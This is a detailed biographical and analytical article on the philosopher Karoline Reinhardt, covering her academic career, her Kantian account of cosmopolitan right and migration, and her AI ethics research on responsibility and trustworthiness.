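# Karoline Reinhardt: a career from Kantian political philosophy at Tübingen to applied ethics at Passau

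## Education, posts and awards, 2006 to 2026

Karoline Reinhardt is a German philosopher who works on the ethics of migration and of artificial intelligence. She has been professor of applied ethics at the University of Passau since 2022. Before that she spent most of sixteen years at the University of Tübingen, first as a student and then as a researcher. She became known for her dissertation, in which she used the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea of cosmopolitan right to ask what states and migrants owe each other today. Cosmopolitan right is the branch of public law that governs relations between states and foreigners. The dissertation won two prizes and became a book in 2019. That same year she took a post at Tübingen's ethics centre, where she turned to digital technology, and she has published on both that and migration since.

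### Studies and doctorate

Reinhardt studied philosophy and political science at Tübingen from 2006 to 2012 and left with a Magistra Artium, an older German degree roughly equal to a master's. These dates and most of those that follow come from the CV on her University of Passau staff page, *Prof. Dr. Karoline Reinhardt*. She spent the academic year 2009–2010 as a visiting graduate student in New York University's philosophy department, with a tuition scholarship from the university and a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service, which sends German students and academics abroad. The German National Academic Foundation, a largely state-funded body that picks students for their academic promise, had been supporting her since 2007.

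In 2012 she taught at Ankara University as a visiting lecturer under the European Union's Erasmus exchange programme. She did her doctorate from 2013 to 2017, again at Tübingen. Reinhardt (2019) recalls in the acknowledgements of *Migration und Weltbürgerrecht* that the first ideas for her doctorate came to her at a summer academy. Nele Schneidereit and Oliviero Angeli led the working group there, and she later reviewed Angeli's book on migration and democracy for a philosophy journal.

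Reinhardt had two supervisors, both specialists in Kant's practical philosophy. Otfried Höffe supervised her in Tübingen, where she also took part in his research colloquium, and Katrin Flikschuh supervised her at the London School of Economics, where Reinhardt was a visiting research student in 2015. Dagmar Borchers and Rike Schick wrote the second and third examiners' reports. According to the author's note in the book, Reinhardt studied "in Tübingen, New York (NYU) and London (LSE)". Her degrees are from Tübingen, and her stays in New York and London were visits.

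The German National Academic Foundation supported Reinhardt again, for all four years of her doctorate. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, also supported her until 2016. In 2015 she taught at the University of Graz in Austria on another Erasmus visit.

Her Passau CV lists her at Tübingen's Research Center for Political Philosophy only in 2017–2018, as academic coordinator, but the author's note in her book puts her there from 2012 to 2018. The German version of the note explains most of the difference by describing her as a member of staff and "zuletzt Koordinatorin" (finally coordinator). She probably joined in 2012, became coordinator in 2017, and later kept only the senior post on her CV. If so, she worked at a research institute throughout her doctorate.

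### From New Orleans to the Tübingen ethics centre

In 2018 Reinhardt was a visiting scholar at Tulane University in New Orleans. A second University of Passau page, *Professor Karoline Reinhardt*, adds Munich to the places where she has held research and teaching positions. It gives no date or title for that post, and the CV doesn't list it.

She returned to Tübingen in 2019 as a postdoctoral research associate at the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW), where philosophers and researchers from other disciplines study the moral questions that scientific work raises. She worked in the department "Society, Culture and Technological Change". The two halves of her career overlapped, as her book on Kant and borders was still in production when she arrived. She signed its acknowledgements in July 2019, and IZEW's *New publication* (2019) announced the book on 23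 September.

From 2021 to 2022 she was also a postdoctoral fellow at the Ethics & Philosophy Lab of "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a research network in Tübingen. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public source of research grants, funds the network as a "cluster of excellence", a large research programme that wins several years of funding in a national competition.

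The fellowship placed Reinhardt, a moral philosopher, among people who build such systems. One member of the cluster was Zeynep Akata, who became Tübingen's professor of explainable machine learning in October 2019. Akata developed models that explain an AI system's output in ordinary language. According to a notice from the science news service idw, the aim was to strengthen users' trust. Reinhardt has also written about explanation and trust.

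### Passau and applied ethics

Reinhardt arrived at the University of Passau in the winter semester of 2022–23. The university has some 11,000 students and more than 1,300 staff, according to its job advertisement *Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter/Wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin an der Professur für Angewandte Ethik*. Her courses are mainly for future schoolteachers of ethics and philosophy, but students of European studies, political science and history take them too. She also sits on the university's research ethics committee.

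In *What it means to do right and act justly*, a 2024 interview for the university's magazine, she told Jacobi, "Applied ethics mediates between fundamental ethics and specific case types." Fundamental ethics here means general theory about what makes actions right or wrong, and a case type is something like cross-border migration or the use of AI in making decisions about people. Since mediation works in both directions, a hard case can presumably lead a philosopher to reconsider the theory as well as apply it, though she does not spell this out in the interview. She does call communication between science and the public "a two-way process", and she wants ethics to take up questions that people are already asking, such as when it would be better not to use AI at all.

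Reinhardt told Jacobi that people rethink what is right when a new phenomenon appears, when traditions fade and when authorities lose trust, and she gave AI as an example. On the Passau profile page, she similarly says that applied ethics exists as a field because everyday life became very complex and the past century raised questions of great social importance that nobody can handle properly without ethical reflection.

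She applies older philosophy to such questions. She does not treat the history of philosophy as separate from solving present problems, which partly explains how a Kant scholar came to work in AI ethics. In the interview she named migration, digital technology and heroism as her three research interests. On heroism, she asks whether people still need the idea at a time when doing the right thing can be extraordinarily hard. This question is related to her work on supererogation, the philosophers' word for good acts that go beyond duty.

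### Junior professor, professor or chair?

Passau appointed her as a junior professor with tenure track. Germany introduced the junior professorship in 2002 so that younger scholars could become full professors without the habilitation, a second and longer thesis that universities had traditionally required. A junior professor teaches and does research independently for a fixed term, usually about six years. "Tenure track" means that the post can become permanent if the holder passes a formal evaluation. A chair (*Lehrstuhl*), by contrast, is a permanent full professorship that normally comes with its own staff and budget.

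In 2026 the University of Passau variously described Reinhardt as a junior professor, a professor and the holder of a chair. The CV on her staff page, *Prof. Dr. Karoline Reinhardt*, has a single entry for Passau, "Junior Professor of Applied Ethics (tenure track)", running from 2022 to the present. The page's heading still read "Juniorprofessur" in April 2026, as did the postal address on the university's contact page in May, but the university's job advertisement from April was for a post at the "Professur". The heading of her staff page has since changed to "Professor for Applied Ethics". In June the university called her "holder of the Chair of Applied Ethics" in a press release about her new research project on moral errors in language models, *New DFG project researches moral hallucinations in artificial intelligence* (2026).

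The press release is the best evidence for a promotion. It calls Reinhardt's project partner, the computational linguist Annette Hautli-Janisz, a junior professor, so the writer seems to have meant to distinguish their ranks. But the contact details at the end of the release use "Professorship" for Reinhardt, and the English text is a machine translation from German, which can easily swap "chair" and "professorship".

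Passau has also used these terms loosely for years. In a 2024 release about her summer school, the University of Passau called her simply "Professorin", although nobody was suggesting that she had tenure. The university's staff list, *Research Assistants*, lists a colleague at the "Chair of Applied Ethics" but gives his postal address as the "Juniorprofessur für Angewandte Ethik".

None of these documents records a tenure decision. The new heading and the press release could reflect a promotion in the early summer of 2026, or just an editor's preference for the shorter word. It is still safe to describe her as a junior professor with tenure track, the rank on her own CV. She can be addressed as "Professor" in either case.

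### Prizes

The dissertation won its first prize in 2018, the *Kant-Förderpreis* of the Immanuel Kant Foundation in Freiburg. Her English CV lists it as the "Kant Prize", which could be confused with the International Kant Prize, awarded by a different body. The Freiburg foundation honours outstanding dissertations on any part of Kant's philosophy. In its latest call, the Immanuel Kant-Stiftung (2026) offers two awards of 2,500 euros each, and representatives of the Kant Society, the German association for Kant research, help to choose the winners. The foundation's stated purpose is to encourage an ethos of world citizenship in Kant's sense, which closely fits the dissertation's topic of cosmopolitan right.

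Reinhardt won the 2019 Walter Witzenmann Prize, which the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities awards to researchers in Baden-Württemberg who are no older than 35. A metal hose manufacturer sponsors the prize, which is worth 10,000 euros. According to the academy's *Walter Witzenmann Prize*, candidates' work should deal with major social and cultural change or with the effects of technology, and historical studies must show a connection to the present.

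The winners' subjects range from Roman law to Islamic sermons in Bangladesh, so Reinhardt was not competing mainly against other Kant scholars. The academy lists her winning work as "Kant and migration", with a subtitle about the systematic relevance of "cosmopolitanism", as its English page translates the term. Her CV lists the same dissertation as "Migration and cosmopolitan law". She received the prize in Heidelberg on 18 May 2019, some months before the book came out. Her supervisor, Höffe, gave the ceremonial lecture that morning, on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, according to the programme (Heidelberger Akademie der Wissenschaften, *Einladung zur Jahresfeier 2019*, 2019).

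Her third prize is the Young Talent Award of the Kant Society and the Italian Fondazione Silvestro Marcucci. Passau's magazine reported in early 2024 that she had been "nominated" the previous October. By the summer, the congress programme of the Kant Society (2024) listed her as the winner. The society scheduled the presentation for 8 September 2024, at the opening of its Bonn congress for the 300th anniversary of Kant's birth. The American scholar Paul Guyer received the society's senior award, the International Kant Prize, at the same congress.

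When the philosopher Jens Timmermann won the junior award some years before Reinhardt, it was worth 5,000 euros and was given once every five years, according to the University of St Andrews' *International honour for St Andrews philosopher*. His certificate praised "a considerable number of publications", which suggests that the judges look at a body of work. Reinhardt's CV, however, lists the award under her 2019 book, together with the two earlier prizes.

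She also received the University of Passau's 2025 Award for Best Knowledge Transfer for a project called "AI Ethics in Practice".

### Memberships

Reinhardt belongs to the Young Academy, the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' body for early-career researchers, and her CV also lists her as spokesperson of its *Akademie-Kolleg*. Her entry on the academy's website, *Karoline Reinhardt*, includes the phrase "Faculty Member 2029", probably a clumsy translation meaning that her membership runs until 2029.

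She is a member of the German Society for Philosophy, the German Society for Analytic Philosophy and the German branch of the Society for Women in Philosophy. She also advises the journals *Con-textos Kantianos* and *Philosophy & Digitality*.

Reinhardt has sat on the board of the Kant Society since 2024. Hans Vaihinger founded the society in Halle in 1904, a hundred years after Kant's death, largely to support *Kant-Studien*, the journal he had started eight years earlier. The society stopped its activities in the second half of the 1930s and resumed them in Bonn in 1969. Today it publishes the journal and holds a congress every five years. According to the University of Passau, Reinhardt's work on the board is mainly to support younger scholars and make diversity in Kant research more visible.

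## Kant's cosmopolitan right and the ethics of migration

Reinhardt started her dissertation in the summer of 2013, two years before the arrival of large numbers of refugees made migration a bitter political issue across Europe. She came to the subject through a problem in social contract theory, which justifies political power by what the members of a society could agree to. Such a theory cannot settle who the members are, because the parties must be chosen before there can be a contract. Reinhardt (2023) recalls in *Kants Weltbürgerrecht Revisited. Eine Replik* that she wondered what this meant for migrants and stateless people, since decisions about membership greatly affect how people can live. She had written her final thesis as a student on the American philosopher John Rawls and planned to discuss Kant alongside him, but the project became a book of almost 300 pages about Kant.

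### What hospitality grants

Kant set out cosmopolitan right in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and again in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. He needed this third branch of law because neither constitutional nor international law covers a foreigner who arrives in another state, or a people without a state. He limits cosmopolitan right to "conditions of universal hospitality".

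Kant insists that hospitality is a matter of law, not philanthropy. A stranger who arrives in another's territory has a right not to be treated with hostility, as long as he behaves peacefully. He may offer to trade or have other dealings with the inhabitants, but they may refuse, and he needs a special contract to stay beyond a visit.

Hosts may send a visitor away only if this does not cause his *Untergang*, usually translated as "destruction" or "demise". Germans also use the word for the sinking of a ship, and Kant's drafts mention sailors who need a harbour in a storm.

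Kant says little about why strangers have exactly these rights. Reinhardt distinguishes five justifications in the literature. Some readers derive cosmopolitan right from membership in a world community, others from the needs of a worldwide public sphere, its usefulness for peace, or each person's innate right to freedom. She prefers to derive it from Kant's concept of right, which concerns how one person's freedom of action can coexist with everyone else's under a general law. *La 'ruina' kantiana* (Loewe 2023) outlines her argument.

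Human beings have bodies, so they have to be somewhere, and because the earth is a sphere, they can't spread out forever and will run into each other. A person's mere presence in a place therefore can't wrong anyone, and the people who live there have no grounds for treating him as an enemy. They may ask him to go elsewhere, since he has no right to the particular place he would like best. But if he faces destruction in the place he came from, they may not turn him away, because that would amount to asking him to be nowhere.

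### What counts as destruction

Kant never defines *Untergang* ("downfall" or "destruction"). If he meant only death, a state could send a refugee back to be tortured as long as the refugee would survive. Reinhardt argues for a wider meaning, partly from Kant's choice of words. Kant often writes "death" elsewhere, but here he chose a rarer word that he doesn't otherwise apply to persons. A king's downfall is the end of whatever made him a king, which need not be his death. In the same way, the destruction of a person is the end of whatever made him a person.

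Kant defines a person as someone whose actions can count as his own, so that he can answer for them. This requires both what he calls moral personality, the freedom of a rational being under moral laws, and psychological personality, the ability to recognise oneself as the same self over time. Death ends both, and Reinhardt thinks certain kinds of torture, solitary confinement and detention can also end them while the victim is still alive.

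The 1951 Geneva Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to places where their life or freedom is in danger because of race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. As Loewe points out, Kant's test is broader in one way, because the cause of the danger doesn't matter. It could protect people who flee war or famine, or islanders from Kiribati whose land is disappearing under the sea. But unlike the Convention, it may not protect people who would lose only their freedom.

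### Colonial land

Cosmopolitan right also protects the people who already live in a place, because newcomers must not treat them with hostility either. Kant had the European colonial powers in mind, and he praised China and Japan for refusing trade with the West.

Kant's opposition to colonialism raises a difficulty. He holds that people who can't avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and set up a legal order, and that they may force each other to do so. A coloniser could claim to be doing this for a people without a state. Kant considers this excuse in the *Doctrine of Right* and calls such acquisition of land reprehensible. Reinhardt gives two reasons why his position is consistent. First, Kant exposes the coloniser's noble purpose as a pretext. Second, the duty to found a legal order applies only in a state of nature, and the inhabitants are not in one. They have already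 acquired their land, which has legal consequences whether or not they have a state.

On her reading, colonial rule is wrong because it violates principles of right, and it would be wrong even if it left people's moral autonomy untouched or, in some individual case, improved it. She does not, however, conclude that former colonial powers have special duties to the peoples they once ruled. According to Leyva (2023), in *Kant y el cosmopolitismo en el debate contemporáneo*, she thinks Kant's moral philosophy allows only duties owed to everyone, and hopes his criticism of colonialism can serve the purpose for which others invoke special duties. This seems a weak point, since a ban on seizing land does not obviously settle what should be done about land seized long ago.

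### Productive disharmony

In her 2019 book, Reinhardt mainly argues that Kant stands in "productive disharmony" with today's philosophical debate about migration. She takes three authors as representative of that debate. Michael Walzer, a communitarian, thinks that a political community's understanding of itself should guide its immigration policy. Joseph Carens bases his case for open borders on the moral equality of all human beings. David Miller, a liberal nationalist, tries to reconcile a state's right to decide whom it admits with individual freedom.

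Kant shares something with each of them but doesn't fit in any camp. In *A Right to Migrate?*, a 2022 article in the journal *Studi Kantiani*, Reinhardt says that his account allows a high degree of movement across borders and supports unconditional protection for refugees, yet presupposes no right to migrate. She thinks this disharmony is productive because it takes the discussion beyond a choice between open and closed borders. She also distrusts that choice because it isn't clear that Carens's principles would lead to more equal freedom of movement in practice than Walzer's.

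How much movement Kant allows depends on when a state may refuse someone who is not in danger. Reinhardt considers several limits, including a ban on refusing people for arbitrary characteristics, and settles on hostility as the legitimate ground for refusal. A state may therefore consider what newcomers intend to do. If she is right, it presumably can't refuse a peaceful visitor because of his religion, or just because voters would prefer fewer foreigners. Loewe reads Kant as leaving states much wider discretion, a reading that puts Kant much closer to Miller.

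In the last part of the book, Reinhardt tests Kant against five conditions for just membership set by the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib: first admission for refugees, porous borders, a ban on stripping people of citizenship, a legal status for every human being, and a route to citizenship. She argues that Kant also addresses matters Benhabib leaves out, such as emigration. Kant also has a theory of individual duties of virtue, under which citizens can owe newcomers help and sympathy beyond what the law can demand. Reinhardt sees this as an advantage over theories that treat everything owed to migrants as a matter of justice, or all of it as aid.

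Naturalisation is harder for a Kantian, because the right to visit doesn't become a right to stay, let alone a right to citizenship. Benhabib sees "an unbridgeable gap" here. Reinhardt tries to bridge it with Kant's special contract. Contracts are voluntary, so the state seems free to refuse any newcomer, but there can be legitimate limits on that freedom.

### The right to leave

Kant gives emigration only a few lines. He writes that a subject has the right to leave because the state could not hold him back as its property. He says "subject" deliberately, so the right exists in every state, not only in republics where subjects are also citizens. Reinhardt (2021), in *Das Recht der Auswanderung als vernachlässigte Begründungsaufgabe*, tries to supply the argument Kant left out.

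Kant's ban on using people merely as means does not clearly establish a right to emigrate, because a government might close its borders for its subjects' own good or for no purpose at all. Moreover, the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, gives people duties but does not by itself give them rights. The innate right to freedom doesn't suffice either, because it covers only freedom that is compatible with everyone else's, and critics of emigration deny that a doctor's departure from a poor country meets this condition.

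Reinhardt argues that legal relations exist only between persons. A state that locks its subjects in treats them as property, and therefore as things, which destroys the legal relation that makes them its subjects. On this view, a government cannot weigh the right to leave against the need for nurses or engineers. Her position conflicts with those of Gillian Brock, who would allow carefully designed compulsory service and taxes for skilled emigrants, and Anna Stilz, who defends some exit taxes.

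It is doubtful that a state may never stop its citizens from leaving just because it may not hold them as property. A doctor who owes her country two years of service, for example, looks more like a debtor than a possession. Reinhardt replies that neither paternalism nor an appeal to the common good can justify preventing emigration within Kant's theory, though she does not completely rule out another legal basis for it.

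She also thinks that supporters of open borders have neglected the right to leave. They tend to assume that a general freedom of movement includes it, but they allow exceptions for public order or the welfare state, and it is unclear how much of the right to leave remains.

### A stateless person at the border

Suppose a man whose country has withdrawn his citizenship crosses into a neighbouring state and reports to the border police. Reinhardt's argument gives a fairly clear result in this case, though she warns that asking Kant about statelessness risks anachronism and that how to build institutions for it is a further problem.

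A man who has reached a state's territory has the protection of cosmopolitan right. He has done nothing wrong by being there, and the police may not treat him as an enemy while he is peaceful. The state may send him away if another country will take him and he would be safe there. It may not send him away if he would be killed, or tortured until he was no longer a person in Kant's sense. The case is harder if he is in no danger but no country will take him. Taken literally, the test of whether expulsion would destroy him does not help him. But the argument behind that test was that nobody may require a human being to be nowhere, and a series of states that each pass him on to the next would be doing this. A Kantian therefore has good reason to let him stay, but only as a visitor, and he could wait for years without becoming a citizen.

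Cassee (2017) defends open borders in *Zur Verteidigung der globalen Bewegungsfreiheit*, arguing that everyone should be free to choose the country in which to stay or settle. A state may restrict this freedom only where the restriction is a proportionate way to protect moral rights of similar weight. On this view, the police would have to give a reason for stopping the man, who could settle permanently without having to prove any danger.

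Walzer would start from the community's right to choose its own members. The community could refuse an ordinary migrant, but Walzer also defends asylum and wants communities to bring the people they admit into citizenship. So if the stateless man qualified for asylum, he might be better off under Walzer's theory than under Kant's, which protects him at the border but leaves his later status to a contract.

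### Critics and replies

In a review for *Kant-Studien*, Pozzo (2021) called the book "an excellent example" of how the history of philosophy can help with systematic problems. In September 2021, Reinhardt gave the opening lecture at a conference in Campobasso, Italy, where Miller and Carens, two of the three main authors she discusses, also spoke, according to IZEW's *Cosmopolitanisms, Borders and Migrations* (2021). *Kant's Cosmopolitan Right within the Current Debate on Migration* (2022), a short piece in *Studi Kantiani*, is about her disagreement with Miller over how to read Kant.

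The longest discussion appeared in 2023, when the Revista de Estudios Kantianos published three commentaries and Reinhardt's reply. Stuart (2023) introduces them and identifies land ownership, the criterion of destruction and the justification of cosmopolitan right as the main points in dispute.

Loewe accepts Reinhardt's reading of destruction but thinks it protects fewer people than she suggests. For Kant, misery doesn't take away a person's freedom to act morally. Someone in extreme poverty, a woman under the Taliban or a dissident in an ordinary prison can still answer for their actions and know who they are. Only attacks on the mind itself, such as torture or the drugs that Soviet psychiatrists forced on political opponents, would count as destruction.

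Reinhardt answers that the number of cases depends on the state of the world, and that in the best of all possible worlds there would be none. She adds that her reading already goes beyond the Geneva Convention because it protects people who flee from war. She gives the *Zersetzung* ("decomposition") campaigns of the Stasi, the East German secret police, as an example of destruction without physical violence. Stasi officers spread rumours about dissidents, arranged for them to fail at work and tampered with their homes to break their self-confidence.

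The example is powerful, but it doesn't quite meet the objection. Many victims of the Stasi were badly damaged but could still answer for their actions. If they meet the test, it is looser than the loss of personhood, and Reinhardt would need to define its limits. If they don't, Loewe is right about how narrow it is. The imprisoned dissident, whom the Convention protects, still has no clear claim under Kant's rule.

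Loewe and Reinhardt agree about another limit. Many governments now stop refugees before they arrive, for instance by having other countries intercept them. Loewe argues that this too violates cosmopolitan right, because it prevents people from ever making contact. Reinhardt, who had treated such practices as violations of the right to leave, calls his point extremely important but concedes that the duty not to turn people away protects only those who have reached a state's territory.

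Leyva objects that no one can derive a duty from the shape of the earth, and proposes human dignity as the foundation of cosmopolitan right instead. Reinhardt replies that the earth's shape is a condition under which the concept of right applies, not a justification by itself. She argues that bodiless spirits could have dignity without needing rules about who may be where. She adds that dignity might explain why a state must not send someone to his destruction, but not why a people may turn away hostile colonisers. This last point is her best, since any foundation for cosmopolitan right has to support both the limit on turning people away and the right to do so.

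Loewe would add the inevitability of contact and the innate right to freedom to Reinhardt's argument. Reinhardt thinks the earth's spherical shape already makes contact inevitable, since people who walked away from each other would eventually meet on the other side. She says the innate right to freedom presupposes the principle of right and does not explain why groups have a right to refuse newcomers.

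Leyva also asks whether cosmopolitan right goes far enough in such an unequal world. Reinhardt agrees that this is an open question but doesn't want to answer it with a general freedom to migrate. Drawing on the philosopher Eva von Redecker, she argues that people also need the freedom to remain where they are.

The dispute over land starts from the old objection to Kant that if all land has an owner, a stranger trespasses wherever he stands. Reinhardt had answered in the book that states also contain public land. Roberta Picardi pointed out that Reinhardt never examined what public space means in Kant's theory, or how provisional possession, the kind people can have before there is a state, fits into it. Reinhardt accepts both criticisms. She says she only needed public land to be possible to remove the apparent conflict with private property. She also says that she and Picardi are closer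 on colonialism than Picardi's essay suggests.

### Work on migration since the book

Picardi became a collaborator of Reinhardt's, and in February 2024 the two brought twelve early-career researchers from Germany and Italy to Villa Vigoni, a German-Italian centre on Lake Como, for several days of talks on "Rethinking Migration". According to the University of Passau's *Research* page, they wanted to combine the history of philosophy with present-day questions about borders and human rights, and the DFG paid for the meeting.

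Reinhardt's next book on the subject, *Migration, Kindheit und die Grenzen der Gerechtigkeit* (2025), written with Gottfried Schweiger, is about what societies owe to refugee minors. Reinhardt and Schweiger argue that philosophers of migration have nearly always had adults in mind and have mentioned children, if at all, as part of a family. They trace this partly to the contract tradition, whose failure to address membership had prompted Reinhardt's dissertation.

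Reinhardt and Schweiger's standard is a sufficiently good childhood, which they present as an achievable goal rather than part of a perfectly just world. Time matters to the harm that flight does, because a child can't get back years spent in a camp. They assign responsibility to states, parents and citizens, and some to the young refugees, within the limits of their development. They conclude that the present treatment of refugee minors is unjust.

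The concept of moral and psychological personality from the 2019 book appears again here, but now as something that has to develop. This may give Reinhardt a better answer to Loewe than the one in her reply, because poverty and fear may leave an adult's capacity for responsible action intact yet keep a child from ever fully acquiring it. However, this argument applies only to the young.

The two also edited a set of papers on migration for the *Zeitschrift für Praktische Philosophie*, with contributions on exile, cosmopolitan right and right-wing populism. Their introduction surveys the strengths and blind spots of liberal, communitarian, feminist, postcolonial and other approaches, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work.

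In "Kant on Utopia" (*European Journal of Philosophy*, 2026), Reinhardt examines a footnote that scholars had mostly ignored, in which Kant names the imaginary states of Atlantis, Utopia, Oceana and Severambia. She uses the note, from *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), to examine whether he thought an ideal state could ever exist. Her interest in the question goes back at least to 2014, when she published a paper on the absence of migration from Rawls's "realistic utopia".

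## The move into AI ethics at Tübingen and the argument about trust

Reinhardt came to AI through two research projects at the IZEW. In WeNet, ethicists worked with engineers who were building an online platform that accounts for differences among its users. In AITE, philosophers studied whether people can trust machine-learning systems and whether explanations of their output would help.

### A platform that knows its users

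The European Union funded "WeNet – The Internet of Us" from January 2019 to June 2023. Fifteen institutions, including partners in Paraguay and Mongolia, developed the platform and planned trials with 10,000 participants at universities and adult schools. According to IZEW's project page, *WeNet*, the Tübingen ethicists were to develop an ethical framework of diversity for the people writing the algorithms and to deal with privacy. Reinhardt and her colleague Laura Schelenz wrote both the diversity framework and the first privacy guideline.

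The two tasks conflicted, as Reinhardt (2021) explains in *Diversity-sensitive social platforms and responsibility*. Software that ignores human differences tends to reproduce stereotypes, so developers try to make it account for them, which requires data about those differences, much of it sensitive. A platform meant to introduce students to people outside their usual circle, for example, might need data on their religion, ethnic origin or sexuality, and a stalker or a hostile government could use the same records. The danger grows if the platform also helps people to meet offline.

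Reinhardt thinks the added risk to users gives developers heavier duties, which they can't pass on to users through terms and conditions that nobody understands. She doesn't conclude that developers should give up on diversity.

She also rejects the excuse that software is neutral. In 2016 a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned mugshots, while a search for "three white kids" mostly returned pictures of happy children. Google replied that the results merely reflected what was on the web. Reinhardt considers reproducing such a pattern an ethically relevant decision in itself. She argues that an algorithm is morally loaded because its designers build value judgements into it, not just because it has harmful effects, which lightning also has. Those judgements are there even if nobody ever runs the algorithm.

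### Responsibility for risks

Her account of responsibility builds on the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who holds that people are responsible for their own actions but not for everything their actions cause. Any action has a range of possible consequences, and a full description of the action includes how probable each one is. The agent is responsible for these possible consequences, weighted by their probability. Someone who throws paving stones from a bridge onto a busy motorway has therefore done something terrible even if every stone misses.

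Reinhardt adds the agent's precautions to this description. A driver who brakes at a red light may cause the car behind to run into hers. If she checked her mirror and slowed down gently, she isn't responsible for the collision, even though it wouldn't have happened if she had kept going. The severity of the harm matters too, since even a five per cent chance of killing someone is unacceptable. Developers should therefore test a platform on a small scale, involve the groups it could affect, and keep looking for side effects after its release. Reinhardt adopts Nida-Rümelin's approach without defending it independently.

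The approach works better for a single developer than for a crowd. Nida-Rümelin accepts shared responsibility only where people cooperate towards a goal they have openly or tacitly agreed on. A group that sets out to torment someone online meets this condition, but a stranger who shares one of the group's insults for amusement, assuming the person in the picture isn't real, does not. Yet the victim suffers mainly because so many people see the insults, copy them and can find them again years later. Reinhardt therefore suggests a new category, responsibility for "aggregated action", for cases where many small acts without a common purpose add up to serious harm.

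She leaves the details to later work, including how much blame each participant should bear. Weighting consequences by probability doesn't settle this, because one more "like" barely changes the risk to the victim, so almost no blame would fall on anyone. Her best hint is that developers should anticipate what their actions might contribute to once a platform aggregates them. If the same holds for users, the stranger is at fault for joining in something that foreseeably does great harm when many people do it. But he would then be partly responsible for what others do, and Nida-Rümelin's theory was supposed to tie responsibility to a person's own actions.

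The paper ends with six overlapping kinds of responsibility. Developers have a professional duty to make products that do no harm, as far as humanly possible, and must also take countermeasures if a tool could foreseeably lead to disaster. Researchers are responsible for the foreseeable effects of publishing their findings or holding them back. Users are responsible for what they do on a platform and for choosing it, and anyone in a position to shape standards or laws should do so. All of these duties fall on human beings, and Reinhardt resists the trend of treating computers as moral agents because she thinks it draws attention away from personal responsibility. She also calls for binding certification and, where necessary, mandatory audits, both of which became central to her argument about trust.

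### AITE and a hundred guidelines

AITE stands for "Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness and Explainability". The Baden-Württemberg Foundation funded it from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2023, according to the University of Passau's *AITE* page. The IZEW ran it with the Ethics & Philosophy Lab, where Reinhardt held her fellowship.

The IZEW's page for the project *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness and Explainability (AITE)* describes three subprojects. One used epistemology and the philosophy of science to set standards for explainable AI, meaning methods that make a system's output understandable to people. Another derived moral norms for explainable AI from difficult cases of algorithmic decision-making. The IZEW's own subproject studied trust and its relation to explanation. Reinhardt's main paper on trust came out of AITE, and she returned to explanation in a 2025 paper on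 the obligation to explain.

Trust became a fashionable topic in 2019, when an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group based trustworthy AI on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023, *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*). It translated these into seven practical requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. Researchers, companies and public bodies soon adopted the term.

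To find out what AI guidelines mean by trust, Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, pooled the documents from five earlier surveys of such guidelines and added others that the surveys had missed or that had appeared since. The resulting collection had more than 120 texts, including white papers and lists of recommendations from governments, companies and research institutions. Roughly 100 remained after she removed duplicates. (In *Trust in AI Ethics*, a short version for the IZEW's website, Reinhardt (2023) says she analysed about 120, probably the figure before she removed duplicates.) She also left out texts that were no longer online, and she warns that the collection favours documents in English.

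One earlier survey had started from a fixed definition and compared eight guidelines on trustworthy AI. Reinhardt instead looked at how each document used the words. She reports her findings in terms such as "most", "few" and "rarely", and gives references but no totals. Her study is therefore better evidence of the range of meanings in use than of how common each one is.

### An umbrella term

Most of the guidelines present trust as a good thing to build, earn or increase. Only a few warn against trusting too much. The guidelines differ on who should do the trusting, such as the general public, a company's customers or hospital doctors. They are also unclear about whether people should trust the system itself or its designers.

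Reinhardt found even less agreement about what makes AI trustworthy. The guidelines often list transparency, robustness, privacy, fairness, human oversight and benefits to the environment, and one includes women's economic empowerment. No principle appears in every guideline. The documents also mix up trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology, and they rarely explain what to do when two principles conflict, as full transparency and privacy do.

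Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthiness" has become an umbrella term for everything people consider good. Developers can't design a system to meet such a standard, but they can pick the principles that suit them, and users can't tell which ones they picked. She compares trustworthy AI to the mythical land of plenty, where everything is available at any time. She adds, polemically, that people seem to expect AI to meet ideals of justice that they themselves fail to meet.

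Most of the guidelines value trust as a means to something else. An Australian government framework, for instance, says that citizens need to trust AI applications for the country to benefit from AI. Reinhardt agrees that trust has only instrumental value, but she objects that the guidelines leave out its risks. People need trust only when they are unsure what will happen and could get hurt. They often rely on it because finding out more would be too difficult or expensive.

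If so, transparency should reduce the need for trust, although most guidelines recommend it as a way of building trust. Someone who knows exactly how a system works has less to take on trust. Reinhardt concedes that this person would still depend on the people who develop and operate the system.

She also thinks developers can achieve less than the guidelines suggest. A developer can deserve trust, but the user still has to grant it and can later withdraw it. She adds that the guidelines rarely mention working conditions, the resources an AI system consumes, who pays for it, or whether an army could use it. This last criticism is hard to reconcile with her main one. If the list of requirements is already too long to be useful, adding these topics makes it longer. She could reply that they are reasons why people trust or distrust a product, not further parts of a definition, but the same could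 be said of many items already on the guidelines' lists.

### The case for institutionalised distrust

People often misjudge what deserves their trust. In Reinhardt's example, people trust a voice assistant more easily if it sounds human, but a human-sounding voice is no evidence that the assistant is trustworthy. A company could also build an excellent system that nobody wants to use. Companies that adopt ethical standards to attract users may therefore be disappointed, and Reinhardt thinks they need other reasons to keep to those standards.

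The voice assistant also raises a moral problem. People should be free to decide whom and what they trust, even when trusting would benefit them. Nobody should lure them into trusting, so making an assistant easier to trust can make it less worthy of trust.

She then turns to liberal political theory, which holds that social arrangements should be acceptable, at least in principle, to everyone who lives under them. AI now affects so much of social and political life that it has to meet this condition too. Liberal democracies have checks and balances to stop any one body from abusing its power, rather than simply asking citizens to trust the government. Reinhardt describes these checks and balances as institutionalised forms of distrust.

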